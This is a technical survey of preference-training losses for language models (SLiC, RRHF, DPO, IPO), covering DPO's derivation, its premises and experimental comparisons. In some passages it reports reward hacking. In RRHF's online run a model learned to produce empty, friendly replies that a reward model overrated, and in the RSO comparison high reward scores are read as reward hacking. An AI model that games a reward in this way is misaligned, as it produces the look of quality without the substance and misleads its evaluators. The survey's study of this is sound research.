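| SLiC-HF, main version | Ranking or reward model trained on human comparisons |
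| SLiC-HF, direct version | People |
| RRHF, dialogue | Reward model trained on human comparisons |
| RRHF, film reviews | Sentiment classifier |
| RRHF, Wombat chatbot | ChatGPT |
| DPO, film reviews | Sentiment classifier |
| DPO, summaries and dialogue | People |

The film-review experiment in the DPO paper comes closest to the old metric labels. The model continues a review in a positive tone, a classifier estimates the probability that each continuation is positive, and the continuation with the higher probability becomes y+. This is still a metric label because an automatic score orders the two outputs, even though the score uses no target text. Rafailov and colleagues chose this design because it gave them the true reward function, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given distance from the reference model.

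To train Wombat, Yuan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate five responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and ranked the responses by the sum. This gave usable scores for 46,000 prompts. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567 in one comparison, and 548 to ChatGPT's 669 in another. RRHF was the first of the three 2023 papers, so language-model judges were part of the method from the beginning. Zhao and colleagues also note that SLiC-HF works the same way with human or AI feedback.

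The 2023 methods were new in combining human preferences with losses on sequence likelihood. RLHF trained a reward model on human comparisons and then applied reinforcement learning. BRIO and SLiC used losses on sequence likelihood, but ranked candidates by their similarity to a target text. The direct version of SLiC-HF and DPO's experiments on summaries and dialogue applied such a loss to human preference labels without an intermediate model. The 2022 loss could already have been used this way, but neither BRIO nor SLiC did so.

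### The return of automatic labels

Maintaining that direct connection has taken a lot of human work. Stiennon and colleagues' dataset took thousands of hours to label, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still describes collecting human preference labels as a key bottleneck. Several training pipelines published in 2026 use DPO's loss but let a model choose the pairs.

*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on a family of small models, describes a final stage of online DPO in which a reward model scores the model's own generations. For the reasoning models, the developers remove the written reasoning first, so the reward model scores only the answer.

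Research papers build their pairs in much the same way. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) takes its scores from a rubric and drops pairs with equal scores or with lengths more than 100 words apart. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a judge to grade 16 outputs for each input, then pairs the best with the worst and the second best with the second worst.

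These procedures closely resemble the metric-ranked training of 2022, in which an automatic score also ordered the model's own candidates. The filter on scores has a precedent in Hopkins and May (2011), who discarded pairs with too small a score gap. *SCURank* (2026) still uses BRIO's loss, ranking the candidates by how many important pieces of information they contain.

### How a learned preference score differs from ROUGE

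The most direct evidence that the new automatic scores are better than ROUGE, which they replaced, comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who compared ROUGE with reward models trained on human comparisons. On pairs of summaries from their feedback-trained model, ROUGE agreed with labelers no more often than chance, while the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also generated many summaries per post, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people to judge it. As the number of summaries grew, selection by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than selection by any of the reward models.

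A learned score can also reflect meaning. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of people in human-written summaries, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The two versions use nearly the same words, so a metric that counts shared words has little basis for distinguishing them.

Learned scores also have faults that training can exploit. The same reward model undervalues brevity. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A bias like this may partly explain why SLiC-HF's summaries became more than 50% longer.

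Language-model judges can be unreliable. Liu, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4's choice changed in about half of the comparisons when they swapped the order of the two summaries, and that it chose the second summary 74% of the time. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, it preferred summaries from the model trained on GPT-4's rankings to its own, while crowd workers preferred GPT-3.5's summaries by 61 to 39. Both judges date from 2023, but *SCURank* still cites the instability of GPT-based ranking as its reason for using a different method.

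Rafailov and colleagues reached a more favourable view of GPT-4. When people compared summaries from DPO and PPO, they agreed with GPT-4 on 67% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the prompt, and with each other on 65%. The two findings can be reconciled because a judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be unreliable when the summaries are close in quality. On such pairs, Liu, Shi and colleagues' experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) avoids the problem by designating one "gold-standard judge" and measuring both the other judges and the models trained on their verdicts against it. This gives the experiment a consistent standard, but its results depend on how well that judge represents people.

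A reward model can at least improve with more data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. They also collected new comparisons on the outputs of their improved models and retrained the reward model on them, so that it learned from the kind of text it would score next. ROUGE can't be improved this way, because it only compares an output with the target text.

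## The Bradley-Terry derivation of DPO, premise by premise

In the ranking losses of RRHF and SLiC-HF, the size of a score gap has no meaning, and the margin, if there is one, is tuned. Rafailov and colleagues instead derived DPO's loss from the RLHF objective, so each part of the loss corresponds to something in RLHF. The derivation is short but relies on four premises, all of which later papers have challenged: that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the language model can express the optimal policy, that the data cover the outputs that matter, and that minimizing the loss on a fixed dataset enforces the KL penalty.

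### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the penalized reward that RLHF maximizes, averaged over the model's own responses:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If π can be any probability distribution over responses, this problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns it into minimizing the average of

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

which is the same as the average of log π(y|x) minus the logarithm of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That last product is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Its sum over all possible responses is the *partition function*, Z(x), and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

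π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence of π from π\*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is π\*, the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β is 1:

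| Response | Reward | Probability under π_ref | Probability under π\* | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Here Z(x) is 2.79 and its logarithm is 1.03. Each log-ratio is the reward minus 1.03.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different outputs of 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for π\* to earlier work and note that the formula is hard to use in practice because estimating Z(x) takes so much computation.

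They get around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward is β times the log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels:

P(y+ preferred to y−) = σ(β log [π\*(y+|x) / π_ref(y+|x)] − β log [π\*(y−|x) / π_ref(y−|x)])

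In the table, C's log-ratio exceeds B's by 1.00, which is also the difference between their rewards, and the calculation does not need Z(x).

The last step replaces π\*, which nobody has, with the model in training, and adjusts that model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log [π(y+|x) / π_ref(y+|x)] − β log [π(y−|x) / π_ref(y−|x)])

RLHF already trained its reward models with the loss −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)). DPO keeps this loss but replaces the reward model's output with β times the log-ratio, called the *implicit reward*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution can still represent any preferences that Bradley-Terry allows. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, for any reward function there is a language model whose implicit rewards differ from it only by a constant for each prompt.

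The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive a loss for these from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, each picking the best of the responses that remain. This loss is DPO's counterpart to the list-wise losses of BRIO and SLiC. But in the film-review experiment, they split the four scored continuations of each prompt into six pairs instead of using the full ranking.

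### What one update does

The gradient shows how the loss changes the model. For one pair it is

−β · w · [∇ log π(y+|x) − ∇ log π(y−|x)]

where w = σ(implicit reward of y− minus implicit reward of y+). Following it downhill raises the sequence likelihood of y+ and lowers that of y−, just as SLiC's rank loss does. The weight w is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong answer. At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair in which y+ leads by 2 has a weight of 0.12, and one in which it trails by 2 has a weight of 0.88. (The appendix of the DPO paper has the two responses in w the wrong way round, while the main text is correct.) Because the reference model is frozen, it has no gradient of its own and affects the update only through w.

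With a hinge loss, the weight is 1 until the gap reaches the margin and 0 afterwards, whereas DPO's weight falls gradually and never reaches zero.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this weighting matters because the model can degenerate without it. They tested *unlikelihood training*, which raises log π(y+|x) and lowers log π(y−|x) with constant weights. On Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words of summary and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They attribute this to lowering likelihoods without constraint.

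The unlikelihood training in that experiment has no stopping point, since the log-probability of y− can fall without limit. The result shows that the push has to end or weaken at some point, but not that the logistic weight is better than a hinge, which Rafailov and colleagues did not test. A hinge loss also pushes with constant force, but it stops at the margin, and SLiC-HF produced good summaries of Reddit posts with a hinge loss and a cross-entropy term.

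### The Bradley-Terry premise

The Bradley-Terry model cannot describe some preferences because it predicts every preference from a difference between two rewards. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the log-odds of each preference are about 0.85. Under the model, these add up to the log-odds of preferring A to C, so about 84.5% of people must prefer A to C. If the real share is 75%, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, even though the majority preferences give a consistent order of A, B, C.

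Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this condition into a measure of how badly Bradley-Terry fits. For three responses A, B and C, they add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, then square the sum and average it over many sets of three. The average is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Otherwise, if the preference probabilities and the model's predictions stay away from 0 and 1, DPO's loss cannot fall to the level an unrestricted predictor could reach, however large the network.

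This limits DPO, but it is no reason to prefer RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first released in October 2023) that the two methods have the same optimum whether or not people's preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The proof requires only that the best-fitting rewards are finite.

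Their main objection is that those rewards can be infinite. If everyone prefers y+ to y−, the Bradley-Terry model can only match the data with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives y− a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect. Small samples make this worse because they can be unanimous even when the population is not. If 80% of people prefer y+, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and data from a single rater will always be unanimous.

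Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem using three possible responses and one comparison for each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. At every value of β they tried, DPO moved nearly all the probability to A. They argue that RLHF is better protected in practice because its reward models are regularized and underfit the data, so they never reach infinite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

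Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how log-odds behave near certainty. Their general objective maximizes the average of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability that a person prefers the model's response to one drawn from the data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. When preferences follow Bradley-Terry, choosing log-odds for Ψ gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. On that scale, moving from 99% to 99.9% counts for 2.31, while moving from 50% to 60% counts for only 0.41. Azar and colleagues use p itself instead, which cannot exceed 1. They call the result Identity Preference Optimization, or IPO, and derive this loss from it:

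(log-ratio of y+ − log-ratio of y− − 1/(2β))²

The gap between the log-ratios now has a target, and the loss penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short. In the three-response test, IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was high. But the experiments used at most four possible responses and no text, and Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

### Where each loss settles when raters disagree

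The difference between the losses is easiest to see when raters disagree. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and 70% prefer y+. Their labels push the gap between the two scores up, and the labels from the other 30% push it down. Training settles where the two balance.

Under the logistic loss, each label's gradient shrinks as the log-ratio gap fits that label better. If 70% of the labels favor one response, the opposing gradients cancel when the predicted preference, σ(β × log-ratio gap), is also 70%. The implicit reward gap is then ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so at β = 0.1 the log-ratio gap is 8.47.

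Under the hinge loss, while the gap is below δ, the majority's labels raise it with a constant gradient of 0.7 and the minority's lower it with a constant gradient of 0.3, so the gap grows until it reaches δ. Beyond δ, only the minority's labels still contribute a gradient, which brings the gap back to δ.

At β = 0.1, IPO's loss pulls the gap towards 1/(2β) = 5 for each majority label and towards −5 for each minority label. The gap settles at the weighted average, 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.

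| Share preferring y+ | Logistic (DPO), β = 0.1 | Hinge | Squared (IPO), β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.01 | δ | 0.5 |
| 70% | 8.47 | δ | 2 |
| 90% | 21.97 | δ | 4 |
| 99% | 45.95 | δ | 4.9 |
| 100% | Grows without limit | δ or anything above | 5 |

In the hinge column, the gap is between sequence likelihoods for SLiC's loss and between log-ratios for losses that include a reference model.

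The table shows what the derivation added to the older ranking losses. Under the hinge loss, a 55% majority and a 99% majority lead to the same gap, so the model learns only the direction of the preference. Under the logistic loss, the gap also estimates the preference's strength, and multiplying it by β and applying σ recovers the 70%. Wills and colleagues state the general result that, across all pairs, the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted gap equals the log-odds of the human preference. The derivation also ties β to the strength of the KL penalty, so β is no longer just a scaling factor to tune.

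The implicit reward reproduces the 70% preference, but the model's probabilities of writing the two responses do not. A log-ratio gap of 8.47 makes y+ almost 4,800 times as probable relative to y− as it was under the reference model. If the reference model gave them equal probability, y+ now gets 99.98% of their combined probability, whereas with β = 1 it would get 70%. At a low β, the RLHF objective therefore requires the lopsided splits that Xiao and colleagues criticize in preference-trained models, even when the estimate of people's preferences is perfect. IPO's gap of 2 changes the relative probability by a factor of only 7.4.

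In practice, the data often lack the information that distinguishes the losses. If each pair has only one label, the model can only learn that raters disagree about a pair by generalizing from similar pairs. SLiC's comparison of four losses also found that ignoring how much better one candidate was than another did not measurably hurt results, though it used metric labels, which do not conflict with each other.

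### A model that can express the optimum

The formula for π\* assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real language model has a fixed number of parameters, and raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can go wrong even with unlimited data from people who follow Bradley-Terry exactly. When no available model matches the true rewards, DPO picks the closest implicit rewards that the model can express. Closeness is weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, so the result depends on which pairs were collected.

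Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, with all three equally likely. Any change that makes the first response more likely makes the second less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, but this also lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best one. At θ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.88. If most of the comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move θ in the right direction in both cases, because it maximizes the average reward over all the responses the model generates.

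This is a more serious objection than the failure of Bradley-Terry, because it breaks the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that, with unlimited data and perfect optimization, both methods find the best policy if the reward model and the language model are both expressive enough, and that a gap appears only when one of them is not. It also cites earlier work suggesting that the optimal policy may be more complicated than the reward function behind it. If so, a separate reward model is easier to learn than DPO's implicit one.

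Wills and colleagues prove that a large enough network can make the error from limited capacity arbitrarily small, but not the error from preferences that violate Bradley-Terry. This partly supports the objection that a model with one parameter reveals little about a model with billions. However, their result applies to networks that assign scores freely, and it does not establish how large a language model must be for its remaining error to be harmless.

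Gopalan and colleagues tested a correction, AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data its own adjustable reward term. A penalty restricts these terms to adjustments that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a public preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten answer options. The original model answered 25.37% correctly, the DPO version 27.06%, the IPO version 31.73% and the AuxDPO version 39.26%. When they trained on questions from the test's own subjects, DPO reached 46.60%, IPO 47.17% and AuxDPO 51.95%.

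These gains are large enough to take the objection seriously, but they do not show what caused them, because extra adjustable terms could also help in other ways, such as by accounting for noisy labels. IPO's advantage over DPO was less consistent. When Gopalan and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on part of a benchmark of response pairs, its accuracy at identifying the better response improved by 77% with DPO and 70% with IPO.

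### Data that cover the relevant outputs

DPO only learns from the responses in its dataset. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the dataset has comparisons between only the first two. The loss then determines only the ratio of the first two probabilities, so the third response could have a probability of 1% or 90% with no change in the loss. To prove that IPO has a unique solution, they therefore assume that every response the reference model can produce can also appear in the data.

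No text dataset strictly meets that condition, because each prompt has at most a few responses. RLHF partly avoids the problem because the reward model scores new responses throughout training, but this helps only while those scores stay reliable.

Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch in two ways. Their standard recipe samples both responses from the reference model before people label them. When the data come from an unknown model, they first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred responses so that it gives reasonable probabilities to similar text. They also tested DPO on unfamiliar inputs by applying models trained on Reddit posts to CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones in 36% of cases, and PPO's in 26%. This is some evidence that DPO's results carry over to new prompts, but it does not show what happened to responses missing from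 the training data.

Coverage alone is not enough either, because how often each comparison appears also matters. Gopalan and colleagues discuss an earlier argument that DPO needs coverage, meaning a reference model that gives enough probability to every response a trained model might favor. In their three-response example, the reference model is uniform, which is the best possible coverage, and DPO still moves the wrong way.

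In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) draw the stricter conclusion that the pairs should ideally come from π\* itself, because the aim is to estimate π\*. Their method, RSO, uses a reward model to select candidates that approximate such samples.

### The KL penalty without sampling

RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses sampled from the model being trained. DPO never samples from the model during training, so its loss cannot measure that penalty. The derivation shows only that a model at the exact minimum of the DPO loss would also solve the KL-penalized problem. Training stops short of that minimum, and the derivation gives no guarantee about the models reached before it.

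Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, studied what the loss does along the way. They expand the loss around the point where training begins, at which the gap between the two log-ratios is zero. If g stands for this gap, the expansion for DPO is

−log σ(βg) ≈ 0.693 − βg/2 + β²g²/8

The second term rewards a larger gap. The third penalizes any gap, positive or negative, and so pulls the model back towards the reference model. Tang and colleagues show that the KL penalty also reduces squared differences of this kind, but it measures them on the model's current responses, while DPO uses the responses in the dataset.

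*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that both DPO and IPO keep the ratio between the two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio, but not the probability of either response. If both responses become 1,000 times less probable than at the start of training, the gap between their log-ratios is still zero and the loss is unchanged. The lost probability goes to other outputs, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

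Tang and colleagues tracked the squared penalty on the dataset and the KL divergence while training a summarizer. With a high β, the KL divergence grew from about 0.3 to 30 as the penalty grew from about 0.03 to 3. With a low β, the penalty grew quickly and its link to the KL divergence became much weaker. A penalty on a fixed dataset can therefore keep the model close to the reference model only while the two are already fairly close.

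DPO's results are better than this analysis might suggest. In the film-review experiment, where the true reward was known, Rafailov and colleagues compared methods over 22 training runs with different settings. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 chose DPO's output over the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Those models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO over-optimizes as RLHF does.

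Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge a summarizer throughout training. As the summarizer's KL divergence from the reference model increased, its win rate first rose and then fell. The logistic, hinge and squared losses all showed this pattern, with similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences. The best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. The logistic loss needs a higher β to keep the model equally close to the reference because it keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses when the preference is undisputed. The hinge loss stops widening the gap at its margin, and the squared loss narrows the gap if it exceeds a target. Once β was tuned for each loss, the choice of loss made little difference, much as Edunov and colleagues had found in translation.

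### Logistic regression, support vector machines and two meanings of "SLiC"

Liu, Zhao and colleagues had already placed DPO and SLiC in a common framework. Deciding which of two responses a person prefers is a classification problem with two classes. DPO solves it by *logistic regression*, which estimates the probability of each class, using β times the log-ratio gap as the log-odds. SLiC is almost a *support vector machine*, a classifier that uses a hinge loss to separate the classes by a margin. In their notation SLiC's loss becomes

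max(0, 1 − γ [log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x)])

where 1/γ plays the role of the margin δ. It is only "almost" a support vector machine partly because SLiC also has a cross-entropy term. Its score also lacks the reference model that appears in the formula for human preferences. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore put the log-ratio inside the hinge:

max(0, 1 − γ [log-ratio of y+ − log-ratio of y−])

This altered loss is a hinge version of DPO, and its name has caused some confusion. Tang and colleagues call it "SLiC" and cite the SLiC-HF paper. They mention that the original loss also had a supervised term, but not that its score didn't use a reference model. Results for "SLiC" in comparisons of preference losses may therefore concern a loss that neither SLiC paper used, so readers should check the formula.

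The RSO paper compares all three losses on the same data, starting from the same 770-million-parameter model. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L, a large language model, chose the trained model's output over the target text. "Human pairs" are the original labelled comparisons, and "model pairs" are responses sampled from the fine-tuned model and ranked by a reward model.

| Loss | Reddit, human pairs | Reddit, model pairs | Dialogue, human pairs | Dialogue, model pairs |
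|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge on sequence likelihood | 60.54% | 67.34% | 15.69% | 30.66% |
| Hinge on log-ratio | 66.63% | 68.46% | 22.89% | 35.96% |
| Logistic on log-ratio (DPO) | 67.72% | 69.02% | 24.01% | 39.56% |

Adding the reference model to the hinge loss raised the win rate by 1.1 to 7.2 points, and replacing the hinge with the logistic loss added another 0.6 to 3.6. In all four columns, more of DPO's advantage over the plain hinge loss came from the reference model than from the shape of the loss, which is the part that depends on Bradley-Terry.

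On the Reddit posts, the plain hinge loss got the highest scores from both the reward model that had ranked the training pairs and a larger reward model trained on the same human data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues interpret its high reward scores and lower PaLM 2-L scores as reward hacking. On the dialogue data, the plain hinge loss ranked last under both reward models and PaLM 2-L.

The comparison also doesn't test SLiC-HF as published, because it leaves out the cross-entropy term and its default γ of 0.05 corresponds to a margin of 20, compared with 1 in SLiC-HF. Human raters never saw outputs from the two losses with a reference model side by side, and their scores did not clearly favor either loss. With RSO's own training pairs, the logistic version averaged 4.02 out of 5 on Reddit and the hinge version 3.97, while on dialogue the hinge version averaged 3.60 and the logistic version 3.37.

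### Where DPO came from

The DPO paper gives no sign that DPO descended from the metric-ranked losses, although DPO and SLiC-HF look related. Its 51 references do not include BRIO, SLiC, SLiC-HF or RRHF. The absence of SLiC-HF means little because it appeared in the same month as DPO, but BRIO and SLiC had been public for months. The references do include earlier work that trained summarizers by reinforcement learning, as well as the unlikelihood method.

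For the closed-form optimum, Rafailov and colleagues cite reward-weighted regression and later work along the same lines. Reward-weighted regression, a method from 2007, trains a policy to imitate its own actions, with more weight on those that received higher rewards. For the KL-penalized objective, Rafailov and colleagues cite research from 2017 and 2020 on fine-tuning sequence generators and dialogue models. The paper's statement of contributions supports this account, crediting Archit Sharma with starting the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, and Rafael Rafailov with proposing the use of language models as reward models and deriving the loss.

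The derivation does not depend on the earlier papers, although a missing citation cannot prove that nobody in the group had read them. The optimum came from reinforcement learning, and the logistic loss on pairs came from reward modelling. Treating ranking as the classification of pairs was older still; Hopkins and May did it for machine translation in 2011. The new step in DPO was to write the reward as a log-ratio, so that the loss for training a reward model could train the language model directly. The RSO paper made the link to SLiC explicit four months later, and its seven authors include all six from SLiC-HF.

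## The reference model inside the score

In the RSO comparison, most of DPO's advantage over the plain hinge loss came from the reference model. By 2023, RLHF had long penalized a model's distance from a reference model, and SLiC had tried using one in a separate part of its loss in 2022. DPO was new in scoring each response relative to the reference model. As a result, a model can do well on DPO's loss while still assigning a higher probability to the worse response.

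### Where earlier methods put the anchor

SLiC uses a regularization term to keep the model near its fine-tuned state, and Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of it. One was cross-entropy training on the target text. The other was a KL penalty that compares the calibrated model's probabilities with the fine-tuned model's at each token of the target text. The KL version improved the combined ROUGE measure by 4.09% and the cross-entropy version by 4.06%, against 3.48% without regularization. These averages deserve some caution, because the results on the Reddit stories are identical with the KL penalty and without regularization for all three ROUGE variants.

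SLiC's KL penalty uses text that a person wrote, whereas the one in RLHF uses responses the model has just written. A model trained with SLiC could therefore keep its predictions on the human-written text and still change a good deal in what it writes by itself. SLiC's penalty also has no effect on how the ranking loss scores a candidate.

In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues chose cross-entropy because it had worked about as well as the KL penalty and does not need a second copy of the fine-tuned model. They had made the reference model optional in SLiC, and they dropped it to save memory in the same month that DPO made one essential.

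RRHF also omits the reference model, but Yuan and colleagues give a theoretical reason as well. PPO keeps sampling from its model as training changes it, while RRHF samples before training starts, so the KL term "degenerates". The reasoning appears to be that every log-ratio is still zero before training, so the penalty cannot change the ranking.

That is correct about the ranking, but the model can still drift once training begins. Yuan and colleagues checked the trained models with *perplexity*, which measures how poorly another language model, in this case a medium-sized GPT-2, predicts a text. Unnatural text usually has high perplexity. RRHF hardly changed Alpaca's perplexity, which went from 14.34 to 14.75. When they started from LLaMA, the model from which Alpaca was made, perplexity rose from 20.78 to 67.12 with candidates from diverse beam search but fell to 17.03 with ordinary beam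 search. Sampling in advance can evidently be enough to keep the model from drifting, depending on the samples.

| Method | Anchor | Text it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Log-ratio, subtracted from the reward | The model's new responses |
| BRIO | Cross-entropy | Target text |
| SLiC | Cross-entropy or token-level KL penalty | Target text |
| RRHF | Cross-entropy | Highest-reward response |
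| SLiC-HF | Cross-entropy | Target text or best candidate |
| DPO | Log-ratio, used as the score | Both responses of the pair |

### RRHF's online run

Yuan and colleagues also tested RRHF with sampling during training. They had Alpaca generate new candidates as it learned, updated the sampling model every 32 steps, and scored the results with the reward model. The average reward quickly rose to 0.34, compared with −1.03 for ordinary RRHF and −1.24 for the human-preferred replies in the dataset.

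Perplexity rose to 63.78, and Yuan and colleagues read the outputs and found them friendly but meaningless. Whatever the question, the model generated thanks, a statement that it was glad to help and an offer of more help. Training had led the model to a kind of text that the reward model scores too highly.

Yuan and colleagues then added RLHF's penalty to the reward, with a coefficient of 0.01. With this penalty, a log-ratio of 50 lowers a response's reward by 0.5, which is enough to change many rankings, since the rewards of Alpaca's ordinary training candidates have a standard deviation of 0.66. The average reward fell to −0.86 and perplexity to 19.76. The reward was still better than PPO's −1.03, and they call the performance satisfactory. But the run needed a reference model and a coefficient to tune, both of which RRHF was meant to avoid.

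With only one run of each kind, the exact figures mean little, but the fall from 0.34 to −0.86 is far larger than the 0.04 difference between repeated runs of ordinary RRHF. Both runs included the cross-entropy term, which did not prevent the collapse. It could not have helped much, because it trains on the highest-reward candidate, which here was often one of the empty replies.

### A lower loss with the order still wrong

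DPO's loss can be rearranged to compare two gaps. Let Δ be log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x), the model's gap between the two responses, and let Δ_ref be the same gap under the reference model. Then

DPO: −log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref))

SLiC-HF: max(0, δ − Δ)

SLiC-HF's ranking loss uses the same target gap, δ, for every pair. DPO instead measures each pair's gap relative to Δ_ref, the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. Because the reference model is frozen, Δ_ref is fixed for each pair, and a developer can compute it once before training. This largely removes the extra memory use that led Zhao and colleagues to avoid a second model, although *ξ-DPO* (2026) still lists it among DPO's drawbacks.

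Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a sequence log-likelihood of −40 and the rejected one −20. This is common when the preferred response is longer. After some training, the values are −35 and −25:

| | Start | After training | Order just reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| log π(y+\|x) | −40 | −35 | −30 |
| log π(y−\|x) | −20 | −25 | −30 |
| Δ | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
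| Weight of the pair in DPO's gradient | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| SLiC-HF ranking loss, δ = 1 | 21 | 11 | 1 |

After training, DPO's loss is less than half its starting value, and the pair's weight in the gradient has nearly halved. But the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as probable under the model as the preferred one. At the same point, SLiC-HF's ranking loss is 11 and its gradient has not shrunk.

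Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the rejected response by c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once DPO's loss on it is at most −log σ(βc). Here c is 20, which gives the 0.127 in the last column. If the reference model instead favours the preferred response by the same amount, c is −20 and the limit is 2.127, so the model already ranks the pair correctly at the start of training, when the loss is 0.693. Two pairs can therefore have the same loss even though the model ranks one correctly and the other incorrectly.

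### Ranking accuracy after preference training

Chen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, three times each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. A model's *ranking accuracy* is their term for the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher likelihood.

The loss fell steadily, but the ranking changed for few pairs. In the Pythia run described in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the held-out loss reached its minimum. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the gap on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. The pairs hardest to correct had much longer responses than the easy ones.

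This explains much of the low ranking accuracy that Chen and colleagues found in published models, most of which scored below 60%. The models start with many pairs in the wrong order, and DPO leaves most of them that way. The same may be true of RLHF, which also uses a reference model. In Yuan and colleagues' test, PPO barely changed Alpaca's ranking accuracy, while RRHF, which has no reference model, raised it considerably.

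### Whether the order of likelihoods matters

One reply is that DPO was never meant to rank responses by likelihood. Rafailov and colleagues describe the update as raising the *relative* log-probability of the preferred response, and their derivation aims at π\*, a distribution to sample from. A response that is very improbable under the reference model can remain improbable under π\* even after a large increase.

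Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimum supports this. The formula is derived from the rule that β times the log-ratio gap equals the log-odds of the human preference at the optimum. In the example, β is 0.1 and the reference model favours y− by 20, so the order reverses only if more than 88% of people prefer y+. If 73% do, the values of −35 and −25 are optimal, and y− should remain 22,000 times as probable as y+.

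Sampling also doesn't depend on individual pairs the way the ranking test does. Suppose a model gives one short, bad answer a probability of 10%, and gives each of a thousand good, longer answers 0.05%. The bad answer is 200 times as likely as any single good one, so the model fails every comparison between them. But half of its samples are good answers, and only a tenth are the bad one.

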